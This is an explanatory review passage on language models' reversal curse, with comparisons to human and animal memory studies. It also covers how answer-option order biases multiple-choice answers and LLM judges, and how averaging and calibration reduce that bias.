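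To fix the failure, He and colleagues hid names as whole units, added reversed versions of some facts, and trained the model to work out that if A's parent is B, then A is B's child. They call the improvement substantial, but accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose only from 46.7% to 49.8%, and accuracy on the reverse questions about companies stayed below 3%. The second stage of their baseline training may explain part of the failure, because it hides only the answer to each question. For forward questions, the model therefore never has to predict the entity in the question. The same condition gave 0% in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

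### One fact or two entries?

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states, and their results suggest that even the successful models store a fact and its reverse as two separate one-way entries. Under both training methods, the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart at the point where the model fills in the missing entity. In the masked model, they were about as far apart as the states for two unrelated facts.

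Two states can be far apart and still have a regular connection. In some models of word meaning, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues used a linear classifier (a *probe*) to look for such a regular step from a fact to its reverse. They found none in the next-token model with masking, where reversals looked like jumps to unrelated facts. In the masked model, the probe mainly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same entity. This is weaker evidence that a fact and its reverse are stored separately, because they could still be linked through the shared entity. Neither result rules out a nonlinear link.

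The models had learned the direction of the relation as well as the link between the two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than ..." with "femp", as one would want from a model that understands the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that such a model might count as generalising in its behaviour, however it stores the fact.

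Editing experiments also suggest that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited individual facts in LLaDA and Dream by changing early-layer weights. They found that the internal state a model uses to look up a fact depends on the direction of the question and the wording of the relation, which is consistent with the trouble LLaDA had with "Whose child is A?" Editing methods borrowed from autoregressive models left reverse answers unchanged. When they made a separate edit for each direction, reverse accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

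Ma and colleagues' claim to have broken the curse does not conflict with this evidence, because they counted their language model's correct answers and did not examine how it stored the couples. Their theory does suggest a way to get a single two-way record. In the one-couple table above, the matrix with the smallest norm consists entirely of ones, and a single component, $(1,1)^\top(1,1)$, produces both the forward and the reverse answer. Whether anything like this happens in the Llama model is unknown. A comparison of its internal states like Coda-Forno and colleagues' would be a good test.

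Their result qualifies the rule that a model must be trained to predict A from B. The Llama model was never trained to predict "Alice" after "Bob", but it was trained to predict "Alice" as the wife of "Alice's husband", which is close to the reverse fact with a description in place of Bob's name. Training the model to predict "Alice" was not enough by itself, since "The name of Alice is Alice" also did that and failed.

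### Changing the architecture

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) tried to build a model that connects the two directions. *Binding*, in cognitive science, means combining scattered information into one concept, as when a reader realises that two descriptions both refer to Paris. Wang and Sun argue that language models don't bind a person they read about to the same person when that person is a possible answer.

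Wang and Sun first removed names and gave each entity a single learnable vector. Standard transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned to reverse facts after training on other facts in both directions. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.975. This score averages one divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect. When they gave the entities two-token names, with first and last names shared among them, accuracy was 0.0%. This fits Ma and colleagues' success with one-token names, and suggests that next-token prediction causes the failure only in combination with something else, such as the need to assemble concepts from tokens.

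That conclusion is uncertain. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used one token per entity in their abstract facts and showed nearly all other facts in both directions, but their next-token model still failed. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the highest test score of any saved version of the model, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and Sun propose two obstacles. A model may represent an entity differently when reading it and when predicting it. It may also mix up entities with similar names while learning. Suppose names $a$ and $b$ activate the same layer in patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the representation of $a$ by

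$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top \beta)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the correction required for $a$. The second is a correction intended for $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns, so training on one Smith disturbs what the model has learned about another.

To deal with the first obstacle, Wang and Sun had the model predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.864 in the shallowest model but was only 0.230 in the deepest, as one would expect if the disturbance builds up from layer to layer. Widening the model helped a little. Adding a *memory layer*, which in effect gives each name its own slot, helped much more, though it did not help a standard transformer without the new prediction target.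 Wang and Sun had to tell the model where each entity's name began and ended, and the memory layer relied on every entity having exactly one name. They did not test the design on ordinary text, where names are not marked and an entity can have several.

### Teaching a model to search

A model that stores facts in only one direction can still answer a reverse question by going through them one by one. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. In one successful example, the model was asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, then that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and continued until it found a match.

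The trained model did better than one with ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. The trained model's accuracy on the first attempt was still low, and well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt. It could recall a description incorrectly or never produce the right name. But the search behavior carried over to a separate set of invented facts for which the model had received no reasoning training. The rival method in that experiment, adding inferred facts to the training text, helped only with the set that received the additions.

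Chaudhry and colleagues used a list of 120 names and had trained the model to produce names from it at random so that it could recall them at all. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son comes with no such list, so the model would have to narrow down the candidates itself.

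## Do people and other animals fail to reverse what they learn?

People sometimes have to recite a sequence forwards to work out what comes before a given item. Someone who knows the alphabet by heart may still need to start at M or N to find the letter before Q, and GPT-4 did something similar to find the Bible verse before a given one. Berglund and colleagues use examples like this to ask whether people have a reversal curse too. They note that people recite the alphabet and memorised poems more slowly backwards, and cite five studies in which people found it harder to recall a sequence in reverse. But they know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

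### Reciting backwards and answering backwards

People may struggle to repeat the digits 7, 2, 9, 4 in reverse because they have to remember the order of the digits and then rearrange them. Answering who directed *A Journey Through Time* requires only one step, from the film to Daphne Barrington, so trouble with reversing digits is weak evidence that people would struggle with this question.

The proper comparison for backward recitation is GPT-4's trouble recalling the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*. People show a similar asymmetry. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reports that when people recall a list of words in any order, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the next on the list as to the previous one. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found a forward advantage even with groups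 of three words. GPT-4's asymmetry was far larger, though a novel and a word list are too different for a direct comparison.

### Learned word pairs

Experiments on pairs of words come closer to the reversed question. People study pairs such as "absence – hollow", then see one word and try to recall the other. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people store each pair as two separate links, one in each direction, or as a single link that works equally well in both.

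A simple mathematical model of memory makes the difference clear. It represents each word as a vector of features and stores all the pairs in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_j \mathbf{b}_j \mathbf{a}_j^{\top}.$$

If the vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, then $W\mathbf{a}_k = \mathbf{b}_k$ but $W\mathbf{b}_k = 0$. This memory has a complete reversal curse, for much the same reason as Jeon and colleagues' table of next-token scores. Backward recall requires a second term for each pair:

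$$W = \sum_j \left(\gamma_{f,j}\, \mathbf{b}_j \mathbf{a}_j^{\top} + \gamma_{b,j}\, \mathbf{a}_j \mathbf{b}_j^{\top}\right),$$

where $\gamma_{f,j}$ and $\gamma_{b,j}$ are the strengths of the forward and backward links. If the two strengths vary independently from pair to pair, there are two links. If they always match, there is in effect one. Average scores can't settle the matter, because two independent links could be equally strong on average.

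Kahana therefore tested every pair twice. Fifteen students studied six lists of 12 noun pairs, reading each pair aloud from left to right. On the first test, they recalled 56.9% of the words when tested forwards and 56.5% when tested backwards. The correlation between a student's two tests of a pair, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 when both tests were in the same direction and 0.91 when the direction changed. If the forward and backward links were independent, the second correlation would have been much lower.

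Aenugu and Huber object that differences between people and between word pairs can create the appearance of symmetry. A student with a good memory, for example, tends to do well on tests in both directions. Kahana's comparison with same-direction tests partly addresses this, since a good memory would raise both correlations. But if it raises both almost to 1, any difference between them would be hard to detect.

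Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) present a stronger challenge in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*. They alternated forward and backward tests, showed the correct answer after each one, and measured whether practice in one direction helped with the other. It helped for unrelated words, such as "baker – mountain", where accuracy rose by 10 percentage points from forward to backward tests in one experiment and by 13 in another. For related words, such as "teacher – classroom", the rises were only 3 and 2 points, and neither was statistically significant. In the second experiment, accuracy on related pairs rose by 9 points between the second and third tests, so people still had room to improve.

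Most facts connect things that are related in meaning, so the related pairs are probably the better guide to how people store facts. If so, people may keep two records of a fact, one for each direction, as the successful models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments seem to. But the people in Popov and colleagues' study had both records early on. They recalled related pairs about as well on the first backward test as on the forward test before it, though by then they had restudied every pair. GPT-3 had only one record after training on 30 different wordings of a fact.

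Pair learning is not always symmetric. Kahana's review describes a method in which people see A and repeatedly guess B before the answer appears, which is about as close as human learning gets to next-token training. This reliably makes forward recall better than backward recall, probably because producing B so often makes it easier to retrieve. In another experiment, people practised in the forward direction for 15 rounds, and when they switched direction, their response times went back almost to where they had started. But across the studies that found a difference in recall, it was typically under 10% and often depended on the words used. For example, nouns are better cues than adjectives, whichever comes first.

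Kahana's students also knew they could be tested in either direction, so they had a reason to rehearse both, whereas next-token training does not push a model to learn the reverse direction.

### The same facts for people and models

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same new facts, which ranked five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, by their supposed skill at chess. During training, 72 people judged statements about neighbours in the ranking as true or false and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. Afterwards, the participants judged statements with the names reversed and statements about pairs who were not neighbours.

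The 54 people who had learned the original statements well enough answered about 86% to 90% of the whole test correctly, and their accuracy was high on reversed statements too. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three open models from 2024, each with around 70 billion weights. All three scored 100% on the statements they were trained on but performed at chance on the reversed ones.

Many people had combined the statements into a single ranking while learning, without being asked. They answered every type of question at about the same speed. Others remembered the statements separately and took longer over reversed ones, which suggests that they worked out the reversal when they needed it. Neither group seems to have relied on a stored link that worked in both directions.

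This is the closest comparison between people and models, but its test is easier than the original test of GPT-3. Every true-or-false statement contained both names, so people never had to produce a missing one. They also took the test shortly after training, with only some arithmetic in between. Han and McClelland excluded a quarter of the people for learning too little, so the results apply to successful learners.

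### Pictures, sounds and symbols in people and macaques

Verbal tests don't show whether an animal knows a reversed link but can't express it. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, avoided this problem by measuring surprise in the brains of people and macaque monkeys. In their first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each of an object and a spoken nonsense word. The object always came first in two of the pairs and the word in the other two, so that neither order would be surprising in itself. Training consisted of 24 presentations a day for three days, and the subjects only had to watch and listen.

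On the fourth day, the researchers scanned the subjects' brains with functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. Of the pairs they presented, 70% were the same as in training, 10% had the usual order but the wrong partner, and 20% were reversed, half with the right partner and half with the wrong one. If someone who has learned that a picture of a toy precedes "glishu" is more surprised when a different toy follows "glishu" than when the right one does, the link must work backwards as well. Because right and wrong partners were equally common among the reversed pairs, the test could not teach the subjects the reversal.

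The second experiment used abstract shapes instead of words, because macaques may find speech sounds hard to remember. The monkeys also received larger rewards after some objects, to keep their attention. The experiment involved 24 people and three macaques, one of which had been in the first experiment.

| Subjects | Surprise in the learned order | Surprise in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 31 people, objects and words | Yes, across frontal, parietal and temporal areas | Yes, with no significant difference |
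| 2 macaques, objects and words | Yes, mostly in visual areas | None detected |
| 24 people, objects and shapes | Yes, but weaker than with words | Yes, with no significant difference |
| 3 macaques, objects and shapes | Yes, in visual and frontal areas | None detected |

The difference between the macaques' responses to the two orders was statistically significant in both experiments, which is stronger evidence than finding no response to one order. After the second experiment, 21 people rated how often they had seen each pair. They rated reversed pairs with the right partner as slightly less familiar than the trained pairs, but much more familiar than reversed pairs with the wrong partner, which had appeared just as often.

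The three reviewers of van Kerkoerle and colleagues' paper thought well of it but urged caution. Two were concerned about the small number of monkeys, although one of them found the significant difference between the orders reassuring. The monkeys' surprise was also much weaker than the people's, perhaps because they had paid less attention or learned the pairs less well. In the first experiment, the monkeys showed no sign of learning after three days, so the researchers trained them for two more weeks, showing them each pair about 960 more times. One reviewer worried that the researchers had kept training the monkeys until they got the result they wanted, but withdrew the objection when the researchers explained that they had planned the extra training from the start.

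The same reviewer noted that the people had years of schooling and a lifetime of using symbols. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues reply that five-month-old infants also reversed new pairs in an earlier experiment, so schooling can't be the whole explanation. The reviewer also objected that the researchers seemed to have used the same data to choose brain areas and to measure the size of the effect, which exaggerates effects. A further analysis of the human scans, with areas chosen from separate data, again found no significant difference between the orders. The reviewer also thought the paper's talk of symbols and a human "singularity" went well beyond the finding that macaques reverse a sequence less readily than people do.

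These experiments also differ logically from the model experiments. If a toy always precedes "glishu", it doesn't follow that "glishu" will precede the toy. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge that expecting this is a fallacy, although a useful one for learning names. The macaques' one-way learning therefore involved no contradiction, but GPT-3's did, because "Daphne Barrington is the director" implies the reverse.

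### Other animals

Earlier behavioural experiments, which van Kerkoerle and colleagues review, mostly agree with the macaque results. Twenty baboons learned two pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy, but scored only 54% when the order was reversed, where chance was 50%. They learned the reversed pairs slightly faster when each shape kept its original partner, so they had kept some memory of the link. A chimpanzee called Ai learned numerals and signs for colours and objects, but at least at first she needed separate training in each direction. Pigeons and bees also have trouble with reversal.

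Animals generally fail to reverse pairs they have learned, except for a California sea lion, a beluga whale and possibly one baboon. Animals might learn to reverse new pairs after enough practice with other pairs in both directions, and the sea lion had a lot of training. People get this practice when they learn to speak, because a child has to connect the word "dog" to dogs and dogs to the word. Language models also get it, from text that states many facts in both orders, but it did not help GPT-3 reverse new facts.

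Animals can, however, learn things that only become useful later. Rats that explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty later ran straight to the food or water when they needed it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is a failure of this broader ability. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering events, impairs the ability in some experiments but not in others.

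Lampinen and colleagues propose that remembering an event brings the original information back to mind, where an animal or person can use it in a new way. The equivalent for a language model is having the original text in its prompt. When the researchers gave a model a memory of its training examples, it did better on many tasks that required using what it had learned in a new way, but they had made sure that it retrieved the right examples. A person who hears the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer has to find the relevant memory unaided, and it remains unexplained how people can do this starting from either of the two things a fact connects.

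### A fair test for people

One commenter on Berglund and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* predicted that people would also find it harder to name a celebrity when given the parent than the other way around, because they remember the information as a fact about the celebrity. Another suggested asking each question to a separate group, since someone who has just named Tom Cruise's mother already has the answer to the reverse question in mind.

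A fair test would also need new facts, each stated in one order only. People would read them for some other purpose, without expecting a test. They would answer days later, when they could no longer repeat what they had read, and would have to supply the missing name themselves. As in tests of models, the facts would need to mean the same thing in either order. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" as an example of a sentence whose meaning changes when it is reversed. None of the human experiments described here meets all of these conditions. Kahana's students expected backward tests, Han and McClelland's participants saw both names, and van Kerkoerle and colleagues measured surprise instead of recall.

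People would probably show some asymmetry on such a test, since they do with lists and after heavy practice in one direction. A drop to zero would be surprising, because they recall word pairs well in both directions. The reversal curse therefore has a weak human analogue, but these experiments show no sign that people store facts almost entirely one way. Baboons and macaques may be more like the models, but the evidence comes from arbitrary pairs of sights and sounds, and the brain scans come from only four monkeys.

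## Why does the order of answer options change the answer?

Models have little trouble reversing a fact in the prompt, but they can be inconsistent even when the prompt contains everything they need. A multiple-choice question shows a model all the options at once, and reordering them changes many answers even though the order usually means nothing.

To measure this effect, researchers can ask the same question with its options in every possible order and count how often the model picks different content. A model that switches from A to C because the right answer moved from A to C is consistent. Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so researchers usually try only some of them. A common shortcut is to put the right answer in each position in turn and compare the model's accuracy across positions.

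Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Based on content alone, it would give them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. But it also has a fixed bias towards the first option listed, which doubles that option's weight before the four weights are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| First option | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Answer |
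|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 67% | 20% | 7% | 7% | Canberra |
| Sydney | 38% | 46% | 8% | 8% | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | Canberra |
| Perth | 45% | 27% | 9% | 18% | Canberra |

Each row covers six of the 24 orders, so the model is right in 18 orders and wrong in six. If a test had 100 questions like this one and asked each once with its options in a random order, the model would score about 75%. Another model could also score 75% by getting 75 questions right and 25 wrong regardless of the order. Reordering the options could change the first model's answer on all 100 questions, but would not change any of the second model's answers.

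In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The model scored 67.2% with the options in their original order. It scored 65.3% when the right answer was always placed at A, 68.5% at B, 74.2% at C and 60.9% at D. These four scores also average 67.2%.

A model that favors one answer position can appear to know the answers. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scored 29.2%, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. It had chosen A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions.

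### Slot or letter?

A model that keeps choosing A may have a *position bias*, which is a preference for the first slot, or a *label bias*, which is a preference for the letter. One can write the score of an option with content $o$, in slot $k$ and with label $m$, as

$$\text{score} = c_o + s_k + l_m,$$

where $c$, $s$ and $l$ are the contributions of content, slot and label. As in the radiator example, moving the contents while the letters stay in place reveals only the sum $s_k + l_k$. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) ran into this problem. Some of its models avoided D, and the test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last slot.

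To test whether a model favours a position or a letter, an experimenter can shuffle the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the model still favours A wherever it appears, the bias is towards the letter. Replacing the letters with other symbols or removing them also helps, but without letters the model has to answer in some other way, which can also affect the result.

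Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to pick the best and worst order of options for each question. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.3% in the original order, 94.6% in the best orders and 71.7% in the worst. For InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, the gap between best and worst was 74 percentage points on a set of logic puzzles. An ordinary test wouldn't produce these results, because nobody picks the worst order for every question. The gap still shows how many answers depended on the order, though early research disagreed about the cause.

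Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that a model's answer changes when it is uncertain between its top two or three options and a position bias decides between them. Reordering the options changed accuracy more on tests where the models made more errors, and InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. When asked whether more than one option could be a likely answer to the sensitive questions, the models answered yes more than 94% of the time, but this means little without the rate for the other questions.

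Zheng and colleagues objected that this study never separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. They tested 20 models and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias, and that position had a weaker and less regular effect.

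The result without letters is less decisive than it looks, because removing the letters also changed how Zheng and colleagues measured the open models' answers. They had to compare the probabilities of the full texts of the options. Some models still had a marked bias without letters, and in Llama 2 13B and 70B it grew slightly on two of the three tests. *Look at the Text* (2024) raised a related doubt about the early research, much of which relied on first-token probabilities instead of written answers.

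Ovcharov tested newer models in August 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". In his experiments without questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% when they were Cyrillic letters and 9.0% when they were digits, so the low rate didn't come from the letter A. The labels did affect how often it chose the last slot, which ranged from 31.0% of the time with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters.

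The labels still ran in their usual order in every version, so the first label was always in the first slot. A model that avoided whatever label begins a series would have given the same result, and only shuffling the labels could rule this out. Without a question, a model also has little to base its choice on except the form of the list. Both studies' findings may hold for their own models and prompts. Removing letters doesn't always have the effect that Zheng and colleagues found. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters.

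Ovcharov also found a simple way to distinguish a model's preference for certain slots from its knowledge. Let $q_j$ be how often a model chooses slot $j$. If the model ignores the content, its accuracy with the right answer in slot $j$ is $q_j$, so its accuracies for the four slots must add up to 1. Any excess over 1 comes from the content. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the right answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, but its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it was using information from the options despite a strong position bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the right answer was placed, for a sum of 2.01.

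### How a set becomes a sequence

For most questions, the order of the options shouldn't matter, but a language model processes them in sequence and can use only earlier text to interpret each one. It therefore represents the first option without information about the others, and the last with information about all of them. The model can use every option when it answers, but not equally.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains why this rule favours early positions. A simplified case with two layers shows the idea. Treat the four options and the place for the answer as five positions, and let each position take an equal share of information from itself and from every position before it. After one layer, the answer position has taken 20% from each of the five. In the second layer it again takes 20% from each, but by now the fourth option's position contains a mixture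 of all four options, while the first option's position still contains only the first. The share of the answer that comes from position $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=i}^{5}\frac{1}{j},$$

which is 46% for the first option, 26% for the second, 16% for the third and 9% for the fourth. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, and they carry each position's own information forward separately, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

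Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can counteract a bias toward earlier options. The usual rotary encoding tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours the options closest to the answer. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the two effects compete, and the balance between them changes across layers.

This account explains why order can matter, but it doesn't predict which slot a given model will prefer. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last slot and Llama 3.1 8B towards the first, which could reflect a different balance of the two forces in each model. But in Ovcharov's tests DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the second of four slots 59% of the time, and neither force favours that slot, so models must also learn preferences in training.

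Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes trained on the same data did not consistently prefer the same answer letters. Llama 30B leaned towards A and B, for example, but the other sizes of Llama did not all do so. If the preferences came only from some letters being the right answer more often in the training text, the models should have leaned the same way. The text may still play a part, in combination with a model's size and the order of its training data, which is roughly what Zheng and colleagues suspect.

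The failure can also occur without the one-directional rule. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model that doesn't generate text token by token, quotes a developers' note from the code of a system called Laya. When Laya received five identical options, their scores differed by up to 3.59 depending on the slot. On the usual logarithmic scale, that makes one option about 36 times as likely as another. A model that reads in both directions still needs information about each token's position, and it can learn to favor certain slots if right answers appear in them more often during training.

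### When the options are nearly tied

In the Canberra example, doubling the weight of the first slot changed the answer only when the runner-up was in that slot. If the model had been 90% sure of Canberra, the same doubling would never have changed the answer. A position bias of fixed strength is therefore most likely to change the answer when a model has little preference between the options, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected.

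Survey questions are an extreme case, because a model has no sex, income or health insurance to report. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. They measured "A-bias" as the probability of choosing A, averaged over all orders of the options, minus $1/k$, the probability that an unbiased model would give A with $k$ options. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion weights or fewer. Reversing the options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far more women than men.

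Little remained once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the order away. When asked whether they had given birth in the past 12 months, most Americans in the survey answered no, but base models came out close to even between yes and no. Their answers to the other questions were also nearly uniform. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. For the base models, then, the order had not distorted an underlying opinion so much as supplied one. (People also tend to favour options near the top of a list. But the models still favoured "A" when it stood elsewhere, which suggests a preference for the letter.)

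*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer case, again with questions that have no right answers. Eight models were asked to advise governments on nuclear policy. Each model got every question five times, with the options reshuffled each time. In scenarios about escalating a crisis, which had five options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the option listed first in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected without position bias. Over so many answers the difference can't be chance, but it is small. Across all eight models, every position's share was between 16.5% and 22.7%.

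These totals could hide larger effects, since a bias towards the first slot on one question can cancel a bias towards the last slot on another. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for only 47% of the escalation prompts, but it also chose its tokens partly at random, so the repeated runs don't show how much of the disagreement came from the order.

The bias was much larger in questions about arms control, which had only two options, to cooperate or not.

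| Model | Chose the first option | Chose the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 49.9% |

On average, Llama was about 30 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when it was listed second than when it was listed first. Jensen and colleagues say that the position effects are "not a major cause for concern". That is reasonable for their totals, because shuffling the options balances the slots, but not for an official who asks Llama such a question once. When the question was whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, the models almost always advised against it, and every model's choices were split almost exactly evenly between the slots. This means only that the position effect was too weak to overturn a firm preference, not that it had disappeared.

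The best recent models are less sensitive to order on questions that do have right answers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* put the right answer to every MMLU question in the same slot and repeated this for all four slots. When the models answered without reasoning, accuracy differed between the best and worst slots by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. These figures aren't comparable with Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's, which let the worst slot differ from question to question. Larger models and longer reasoning generally reduced the gap, but it also depended on the language. On questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

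### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a *judge*, which reads two answers to the same request and decides which is better. They use these verdicts to help rank models and can also use them as feedback in training. To check whether order affects the verdict, they usually swap the two answers and ask again. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, its two verdicts contradict each other.

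Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that human experts have compared. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first slot. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. The researchers turned off reasoning for seven models, including GPT-5.4, so these judges might do better in normal use.

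Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges. When it saw the same pair in the same order again, it almost always gave the same verdict, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. Repeated runs would therefore not remove its contradictions. A judge with low bias can also be inconsistent, because reversals towards the first slot can cancel reversals towards the second. For this reason, Norman and colleagues also counted how often a swap changed the verdict. A typical judge changed its verdict after 9% of swaps on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder set of problems with objectively right answers.

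Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare very closely matched summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote the summaries, all about the same length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

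The layout also changed which slot the judges favoured. When the article came after the summaries, all four judges more often favoured the second summary. When it came before them, three of the four switched to favouring the first. In both layouts, the judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. This is evidence against a simple preference for whatever comes first or last, and suggests that the distance between the texts a judge has to compare matters too.

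Zarei and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a judge falls back on position when it can't find a difference in quality. The evidence for this is mixed. The pairs on which a judge reversed itself were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the pairs it ranked consistently, although all the pairs were very similar. But letting the judges call a tie and having them assess each criterion before the verdict reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, so part of the inconsistency came from forcing a choice. A person forced to choose between two equally good summaries might also fall back on something arbitrary.

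A judge's bias can also change from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries, 908 pairs of verdicts showed a position effect. It chose the second summary both times in 794 pairs and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral in the same test.

Scoring answers one at a time against a written rubric doesn't solve the problem, because the rubric is also a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), switching from a fixed order to a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

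### Removing the effect, and what it costs

Telling a model to ignore the order does little. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and asked it to consider them without bias, the spread between letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1.

Asking the question in several orders and averaging each option's probabilities is more effective. With four options, covering every order takes 24 runs, but rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes only four. In the Canberra example, four rotations give Canberra an average of 49% and Sydney 30%, very close to the model's preferences by content alone. If the software returns only written answers, one can count which option the model chooses most often instead.

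In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) used majority voting to correct a system built on Claude Sonnet 5 that answers questions about research papers. The system's score of 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions did not reveal a problem, but it chose D 22 times. Asking each question with the options in three orders and taking the majority answer raised the score to 92%. Only four answers changed, and the system still chose D 20 times, so this is weak evidence for the size of the gain. Voting also required two extra model calls per question.

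Averaging answers across different orders makes the final answer less dependent on the order, but it doesn't change the model, so anyone who asks a question once still gets an answer that depends on the order. Averaging also can't give a model a preference it doesn't have, as the nearly uniform answers to the census questions show.

A cheaper method is to estimate the bias on a few questions and subtract it from the rest. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a label $d$ is a product of two parts,

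$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{content}}(o_d),$$

where $o_d$ is the option that carries the label. They rotate the options for a small sample of questions and average the logarithm of the observed probability for each label. Every label has then carried every option once, so the content contributes equally to all the labels and the differences that remain are the prior. For the other questions, they divide each observed probability by this prior. When Sydney stands first in the invented example, halving its 46% leaves 23%, and Canberra wins with 38%. With four options and a 5% sample, the method needs only 15% more runs than asking every question once.

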